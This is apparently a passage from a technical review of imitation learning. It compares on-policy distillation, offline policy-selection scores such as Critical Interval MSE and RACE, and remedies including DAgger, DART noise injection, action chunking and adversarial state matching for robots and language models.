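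With a 32-billion-parameter expert and a 4-billion-parameter learner, this raised the average score on mathematics tests to 66.6, compared with 52.8 for training on the expert's solutions alone. It is less clear how much of the gain came from showing the learner its own mistakes. When the researchers cut the flawed steps out of the training text, success on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 34.2% to 32.1%. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, that is a drop from 82 correct answers to 77, which could easily be chance. Success was lower still, at 30.8%, when the expert had to continue directly from the flawed step. This fits the idea that experts guide poorly from bad states, but the difference from the original 34.2% is also small, at eight answers.

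### On-policy distillation

If exposure bias causes much of the gap, training the learner on its own text should reduce it. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes an answer, the expert gives its probabilities at each token, and training adjusts the learner's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the expert's. When the loss is the KL divergence from learner to expert, training reduces the divergence between their distributions over whole texts, and it penalizes the learner for writing text that the expert would be unlikely to write.

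Dhakal and colleagues report a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of who wrote the training text. A GPT-2 with 120 million parameters learned to imitate one with 1.5 billion, and its answers to written instructions were scored by their overlap with reference answers. Training with the learner-to-expert KL on a fixed set of texts gave an average score of 17.6. MiniLLM, which uses the same KL on the learner's own text, scored 21.3. Results from other settings are mixed.

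| Learner and test | Trained on fixed text | On-policy distillation | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, following instructions (Dhakal and colleagues) | 17.2 | 17.5 (GKD), 21.3 (MiniLLM) | 21.1 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, questions about images (Chen and colleagues) | 65.0 | 62.7 (GKD) | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 2024 examination (*Backtracking When It Strays*) | 18.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH500 problems (*Backtracking When It Strays*) | 69.0 | 79.2 | 79.0 |

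GKD is another on-policy method. The gains in mathematics are the largest, as one would expect if drift matters most in long answers. But the on-policy learner in mathematics also received the expert's probabilities, while the learner in the first column of scores received only the expert's solutions, so the two differed in more than who wrote their training text. The on-policy learner did worse on one measure, the share of problems from the 2025 examination that it solved at least once in eight attempts (53% against 60%, a difference of two problems out of 30).

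Chen and colleagues suggest that GKD did badly on images because the learner's answers were often wrong, so the expert was giving feedback on flawed text. Many questions in those tests also need only a short answer, so errors have little room to build up. Their one-step method, which never moves more than one token away from the training text, did better than GKD in about half the training time.

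The most consistent complaint about on-policy training is that it takes too many resources. GKD took 2.7 times as long to train as standard distillation in the image study. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* reports that on-policy training used 9.7 times the resources of its fixed mixture of labels, and that the mixture scored slightly higher. The same study found that mixed labels also improved on-policy distillation, so better targets and more realistic states seem to help in separate ways. *Backtracking When It Strays* adds that on-policy methods need a lot of memory and require the expert and learner to divide text into the same tokens.

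Another problem is that in some versions the expert reports only the probability of the learner's chosen token. A low probability discourages that token without showing the learner a better one. Lauffer avoids this with *on-policy expert corrections*, a method related to DAgger in which the expert takes over the task instead of labeling each state. The learner starts the task, and at a random turn, or when it gets off track, the expert receives the full history and finishes the run. Lauffer discards runs that fail the software's tests and trains the learner only on the expert's part of the remaining runs. The method doesn't require the expert's probabilities.

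On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, training on these corrected runs consistently beat training on complete expert runs at both model sizes, and a mixture of the two worked best. Adding corrected runs raised the 32-billion-parameter learner's repair rate by several percentage points. Both kinds of data come from the same expert, so the gain supports the view that it helps to train on states the learner itself reaches.

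Training on the learner's own complete runs often made it worse, even though every run in the data had passed the tests. Lauffer attributes this to habits that don't stop a run from passing, such as repeating a command or reading files for no reason. Training on the learner's part of the corrected runs also made it worse. The useful training data was the expert's behavior in states the learner had reached. Stable training also required simple filters to remove repetitive runs.

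## Choosing a policy and a remedy from the two scores

Training often produces many saved policies, and an engineer has time to run only a few of them. The engineer can shorten the list by choosing policies that score better on recorded expert data. After running a policy, the engineer can use its expert-data error and its divergence together to judge what is probably wrong and which remedy is worth the effort.

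### Scoring only the parts that decide the task

In many robot demonstrations, only a short part decides whether the task succeeds. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. The gripper has to line up closely with the bottle to grasp it, but can then carry it high or low. Carrying takes longer and varies more between demonstrations, so it contributes most of the mean squared error (MSE), even though the path taken hardly affects success.

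Their score therefore counts errors only in the critical intervals, where accuracy matters. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, marks these intervals in the video of each held-out demonstration. Its instructions, which are the same for every task, are to look for purposeful contact with objects, precise movement near a target, and movements that look difficult or risky.

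The next step is to process the policy's predictions as the robot would in a rollout, as Huang and colleagues do, so that the score reflects the actions the robot would carry out. A policy that predicts chunks of actions makes several predictions for the same moment, and some robots carry out their average (*temporal ensembling*). Others use *real-time chunking*, which generates each new chunk so that it agrees with the overlapping part of the previous one.

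They then allow for small differences in timing. Let $\hat a_p$ be the predicted action at step $p$ of a chunk and $a_q$ the recorded action at step $q$. The error of a frame is

$$\min_{P}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\big\lVert \hat a_p-a_q\big\rVert^2$$

where $P$ pairs predicted steps with recorded ones, keeps both in order and, in the simulations, never pairs steps more than one apart. Suppose the expert closes the gripper at the third step and the policy closes it at the fourth. A step-by-step comparison would count an error at the third step. This method, known as *dynamic time warping*, pairs the two closings and finds none. The final score is the median error over all the selected frames.

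Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 policies in a simulator with 49 tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, where −1 would be perfect because lower error should go with more success. The correlation for raw error, which is the median over all frames without the other steps, was −0.61. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of success an engineer would lose by picking the policy with the lowest raw error instead of the best one. Picking by Critical Interval MSE lost nothing in any row.

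| What differed between the policies | Policies | Raw error | Critical Interval MSE | Success lost by picking on raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Which weights were fine-tuned | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 |
| Size of the action-producing part | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
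| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |
| All policies | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 | 42.5 |

Raw error ranked the five policies trained on different amounts of data almost exactly backwards. Critical Interval MSE put them in roughly the right order, but a random ordering of five policies would do at least as well about 12% of the time. The result for all 27 policies is stronger evidence. Most of the gain came from selecting frames, since restricting raw error to the critical intervals alone brought the correlation to −0.78. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so they don't have to be exact.

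On a real robot arm, the results depended on whether the same operators had recorded the training and validation data. Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies at a time, in new surroundings or with new objects. When the operators were the same, the correlation was −1.00 in three comparisons and −0.40 in the fourth. When different operators had recorded the validation data, it ranged from −1.00 to +0.40, probably because a policy could get a high error just for not moving like the new operator. With only four policies, a correlation of −1.00 has a one in 24 chance of arising at random.

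The score doesn't measure how the world responds to an action, so Huang and colleagues warn that it can be misleading for a policy that solves the task in a way not shown in the demonstrations. They also consider it less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory. It probably wouldn't have detected the frozen arms in Cowling's study, because the frames before an arm starts to move are unlikely to count as critical.

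### Discounting what follows a large deviation

RACE, the score by Kim and colleagues that tolerates deviations within the expert's own range of variation, keeps every frame but gives less weight to those after a large deviation. It compares predicted and recorded actions separately for each group of components, such as the hand's translation and its rotation. Let $\delta_g$ be the deviation in group $g$, and $\eta_g$ the allowed deviation, which is a chosen quantile of the differences between recorded actions in similar states. With $G$ groups, the score for step $t$ is

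$$p_t=-\ln\Big(\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}e^{-w_g}\Big),\qquad w_g=\exp\Big(-\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\delta_g}{\eta_g}-1\Big)\Big)$$

A step scores 1 if every group is within its limit. Suppose there are two groups, translation and rotation, and at one step the translation error is twice its limit while the rotation error is within its limit. Then $w_g$ is 0.37 for translation and 1 for rotation, and $p_t$ is 0.63, slightly below their average because the formula gives the worse group more weight.

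RACE multiplies the step scores from the start of the recording up to each step, then averages these products. In a 100-step recording where all other steps score 1, this deviation gives a total of 0.71 at step 21 and 0.93 at step 81.

Kim and colleagues tested whether RACE could detect damage that average error misses. They disturbed a trained policy either slightly throughout a task or strongly while the robot lined up a lid with its box. They chose the strengths so that both disturbances raised the squared action error by about 2.5%. The slight disturbance lowered success by 4 percentage points and RACE by 1%, while the strong one lowered success by 40 points and RACE by 53%.

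RACE is also more consistent than the validation loss. Across the eight simulated tasks, its correlation with success on held-out demonstrations ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, while the validation loss's ranged from −0.89 to 0.97. The loss therefore ranked policies almost perfectly on some tasks and almost backwards on others, and an engineer couldn't have known in advance which to expect.

Kim and colleagues tested ten saved versions of a policy on each of six tasks, in 1,800 rollouts on a real arm. For the three tasks with a diffusion policy, validation loss and squared action error ranked the versions largely in reverse order of success, while RACE's ranking agreed with success. For the three tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, the other scores tracked success moderately well and RACE tracked it better.

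These results use settings tuned to each task. With the same settings for every task, the average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. An engineer with a new task has no success rates for tuning the settings, so 0.69 is the safer estimate.

RACE is more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a winner. It ranked the most successful of 12 versions first in 44% of training runs, but among the top five in 95%. With 60 rollouts, an engineer could test all 12 versions five times each, or five shortlisted versions 12 times each. If a policy's true success rate is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is 20 percentage points after five rollouts and 13 after 12. The shortlisted policies need rollouts in any case, because RACE ranks policies but doesn't estimate how often they succeed.

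### Four combinations of error and divergence

An engineer needs a reference point to judge whether each score is high. Divergence is high if it clearly exceeds the divergence between two groups of the expert's runs. Expert-data error is high if it clearly exceeds the differences between the expert's actions in similar states.

| Expert-data error | Divergence | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
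| Low | Low | The learner copies the expert well, or the rollouts were too few or too easy | Run longer rollouts from more varied start states, and count rare disasters |
| Low | High | A few decisive errors, a shortcut in the input, or bad reactions in states that the recordings lack | Ask the expert what it would do in the learner's states |
| High | Low | The expert chooses at random between equally good actions, or the loss does not measure the action that the robot carries out | Compute the action error on critical intervals, and check that the compared features include everything that matters |
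| High | High | Too little data or training, missing inputs, a network that cannot represent the expert, or a different route that also works | Compare the error on training data with the error on the hold-out, and check whether the rollouts succeed |

When error is low and divergence is high, the engineer can choose a remedy by asking the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches. If the expert would often act differently from the learner, as on the paved shoulder, the learner needs examples from those states. If the expert would rarely act differently, as in the ditch, such examples would not help, and the engineer should instead find the step at which the two policies usually diverge and improve accuracy there. If no expert is available, the engineer can still check for a shortcut by swapping inputs between frames.

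When both scores are high, the training error helps to separate the causes. If the training error is also high, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the learner may need other inputs, a larger network or longer training. If the training error is low, more demonstrations are the obvious choice. A learner with high hold-out error and low divergence may need no remedy, and it would be a waste to collect more demonstrations just to make it press the same lift button as the expert.

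### DAgger: expert labels for the learner's states

DAgger is the most direct remedy when the expert would act differently in the learner's states. It starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, then repeatedly runs the policy, has the expert label the states it visits, and retrains on all the data. In some versions, the expert takes over at random steps during a rollout, less often in later rounds, so a poor early policy does not stray as far. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models, using the expert's probabilities as labels.

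DAgger can also help when both scores are high because the network cannot represent the expert. Laskey compared training on the learner's states with training on the expert's in 100 small grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. Training on the learner's states gave better results with linear policies, which could not represent the expert. Both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate with decision trees, which could represent it. A learner that cannot represent the expert may become less accurate on the original data while its rollouts improve, as can also happen with reweighted recordings.

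The gains from DAgger vary widely. It nearly eliminated failures in Bagnell's racing game. On Lee's drone, one round raised the success rate from zero to 21.1%, but the next round lowered it.

DAgger requires the expert's time, repeated training, and running bad policies. On a simulated humanoid, the policies it ran during training earned over 80% less reward than the expert. That many falls might break a physical robot. Laskey tried to save computing time by retraining less often, but this made the final policies much worse on some of the simulated bodies.

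People can also label poorly. In Laskey's study, ten people taught an arm to push one object away from a cluster. After 20 demonstrations, each person gave 40 more, and separately gave corrections for videos of 40 of the learner's runs. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%. Five of the participants then tried to reproduce their own steering by labeling recordings of it. Their labels correlated with their original commands at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. People labeling a video cannot see the effect of one command before giving the next.

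DAgger can also settle on the wrong policy, as a small example by Laskey shows, described here in terms of roads. Suppose the expert always steers left at a fork, then steers left twice more if the car is on the left-hand road and right twice if it is on the right-hand road. In a quarter of attempts to go left, the car slips onto the right-hand road. The learner can only steer left every time or right every time. Always steering left is better, with an average of 0.5 disagreements with the expert per run, compared with 1 for always steering right.

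With one initial demonstration, there is a one in four chance that the car slipped. The labels are then left, right, right, so training picks the policy that always steers right. All its rollouts take the right-hand road, where the expert gives the same three labels, so right always remains the majority label. Behavior cloning from many demonstrations would train on mostly left turns and choose the better policy. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because always steering right is the best available policy on the data DAgger collected. A learner that could tell the roads apart would avoid the problem.

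### Noise during the demonstrations

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects examples of recovery without running the learner on the robot. While the expert controls the robot, a computer adds random disturbances to the commands, and the expert corrects their effects. The training label is the expert's intended command. This method addresses the case where a policy has low error on expert data but high on-policy divergence, and the recordings contain no recoveries.

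The disturbances should resemble the learner's own errors, but those are unknown until the learner has trained. DART therefore alternates between the two. It trains a provisional learner on the first demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1H\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

An engineer then adds Gaussian noise with this covariance to the next demonstrations, and can scale the covariance up or down to match the errors expected in the final rollouts. If the learner's steering is typically off by 2 degrees, the steering noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, or about 3.5 if the engineer triples the variance. If errors in steering and speed tend to occur together, the noise in steering and speed does too.

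Laskey tested DART with four people who taught a robot to push objects aside on a shelf and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more with each method. Policies trained without noise succeeded in 49% of trials. Success rose to 79% with noise at three times the estimated variance and 72% at six times, which may have been too much noise for the human operators.

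Two-fold cross-validation found no significant difference in prediction error between the methods, and Laskey concludes that the gain came from reduced covariate shift. But cross-validation tests each policy on the kind of demonstration it trained on, so it doesn't show whether noise raised the error on undisturbed demonstrations. The study also measured success rather than the distance between the policy's and the expert's state distributions. Testing the explanation directly would require scoring both policies on the same held-out, undisturbed demonstrations and comparing the states in their rollouts with the expert's.

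In theory, noise can raise the error on clean expert data. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) construct two experts that a single undisturbed run would tell apart. With many control dimensions, a reasonable number of disturbed runs almost never tells them apart, because a random disturbance is hardly ever close to zero. In 100 dimensions, 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius. A learner trained only on disturbed runs can therefore make errors on the undisturbed path that no practical amount of such data would fix.

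Their remedy is to mix disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations. With half of each, and if the expert keeps the machine stable and both behave smoothly, they prove that

$$\text{trajectory error}\ \le\ \frac{c\,H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed demonstrations}$$

Here the trajectory error is the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, capped at 1 per step and summed over the rollout. The noise has size $\sigma$, and $c$ depends on neither $\sigma$ nor $H$. Doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the expert's and the machine's responses curve.

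Random noise in the controls is enough because the learner's errors also reach the machine through its controls. Steering noise pushes a car sideways, as steering errors would. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example of two machines that look the same on expert data. A disturbance that moves $x$ from 0 to 0.01 while $y=0$ would show which machine it is, because the expert for machine A would respond with $u=-0.014$ and the expert for machine B with $u=0.009$.

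Results differ on whether the noise has to fit the learner's errors. In simulations by Laskey and colleagues, fitted noise performed as well as DAgger, while noise of equal strength in every direction did badly. On a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that equal noise worked reliably and that both DART and DAgger did worse. The amount of noise may explain part of the difference. Laskey and colleagues' equal noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every control, whereas a noise level of 1 in Zhang and colleagues' running task moved each control by about 0.4.

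DART needs less computing time than DAgger, about a third as much on the humanoid, and the expert stays in control of the robot. But its disturbances lowered the expert's reward, by only 5% on the humanoid but by up to 25% on a running body. DART also fails when the policy is too simple. With linear policies, it did worse than DAgger on all four simulated bodies, because such policies end up far from the expert's path, in states that small disturbances never lead the expert into.

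### Executing several actions before looking again

Action chunking requires no extra data or work from the expert. It can help when error is low but the learner reacts to small deviations in a way that makes them grow. Engineers often justify it as a way to handle pauses, hidden information or several good strategies. Zhang and colleagues show that it can prevent compounding errors even with a deterministic expert and a fully visible state, provided the machine is stable on its own.

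Suppose a machine follows $x'=0.5x+u$, so any deviation $x$ halves at each step without control. The learner reacts harmfully, with $u=0.6x$. If it observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and is about 45 times as large after 40 steps.

Now suppose the learner predicts four actions from one observation, as if the deviation would halve at each step. The actions are $0.6x$, $0.3x$, $0.15x$ and $0.075x$, and the deviation after each step is $1.1x$, $0.85x$, $0.575x$ and $0.3625x$. After ten such chunks, less than a ten-thousandth of the original deviation remains. The learner predicted the machine's response incorrectly, but its planned actions shrank quickly enough for the machine's own stability to reduce the deviation.

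Zhang and colleagues prove a general version, which requires the predicted actions to be consistent with some stable model of the machine, though not necessarily an accurate one. If the chunks exceed a minimum length, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the expert-data error, whatever the horizon. The minimum length is usually short because it grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine and the policies. The machine must also execute the whole chunk, so the bound does not apply if it predicts eight actions but executes only one before observing again.

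Their experiment on hanging a tool, a difficult simulated task from robomimic, supports this account. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, and varied how many of those the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised success, while the number of predicted actions had a smaller effect. The policies received the full state, so hidden information cannot explain the gain.

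Chunking can do great harm on a machine that is unstable without control. If $x'=2x+u$, an error of 0.001 in the first of eight actions grows to 0.128 by the end of the chunk. An expert that observed every step and applied $u=-1.5x$ would have halved the deviation at each step. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body that is also unstable without control. Adding noise during the demonstrations worked about as well there as DAgger-style methods. Robot arms are often better suited to chunking, because many of them receive target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards each target.

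Chunking makes a policy slower to respond. On Cowling's arm, ACT executed 3.3 seconds of movement between observations, so it could not have reacted during that time if the ball had rolled away. Longer chunks also tend to increase the measured action error, so an engineer comparing chunk lengths by average error might reject the length with the lowest divergence.

### Training the learner to match the expert's states

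If no expert can answer questions but rollouts are easy to collect, as in a simulator, the learner can train to reduce the divergence. One common method trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's, then uses its output as the reward for reinforcement learning.

In the example of the van that the expert keeps centred 90% of the time and the learner 60%, the ideal classifier gives a reward of 0.41 for a centred step and −1.39 for a drifted one. The learner's average reward is

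$$0.6\times0.41+0.4\times(-1.39)\approx-0.31$$

which is the KL divergence from learner to expert with the sign reversed. To earn more, the learner has to drift less. The expert never has to demonstrate how to return to the centre, because the learner can discover this by trial and error.

This makes the method suitable when a policy has low error but high divergence because the recordings lack recoveries. It can also help when both scores are high because the network cannot copy every action, as the learner may still reach the expert's states through different actions. But the learner has to interact with the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their exponential lower bound also applies to methods that infer a reward from the recordings without ever running the machine.

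The main drawback of reinforcement learning is that it needs new rollouts after every round of updates, which is impractical on a robot arm that a person has to reset by hand. But it can work with a single demonstration, as it did for Chang and colleagues' learners on a running task.

The training is also sensitive to its settings, and Hussenot and colleagues found that settings that worked well on one task could fail on another. The reward can stop being informative when the learner is far from the expert. If the expert never leaves the road, a perfect classifier gives the same very low reward on the verge as in a river, so the learner gets no sign that the verge is closer to the road. Starting from a behavior-cloned policy reduces this risk, because some of the learner's states then overlap with the expert's.
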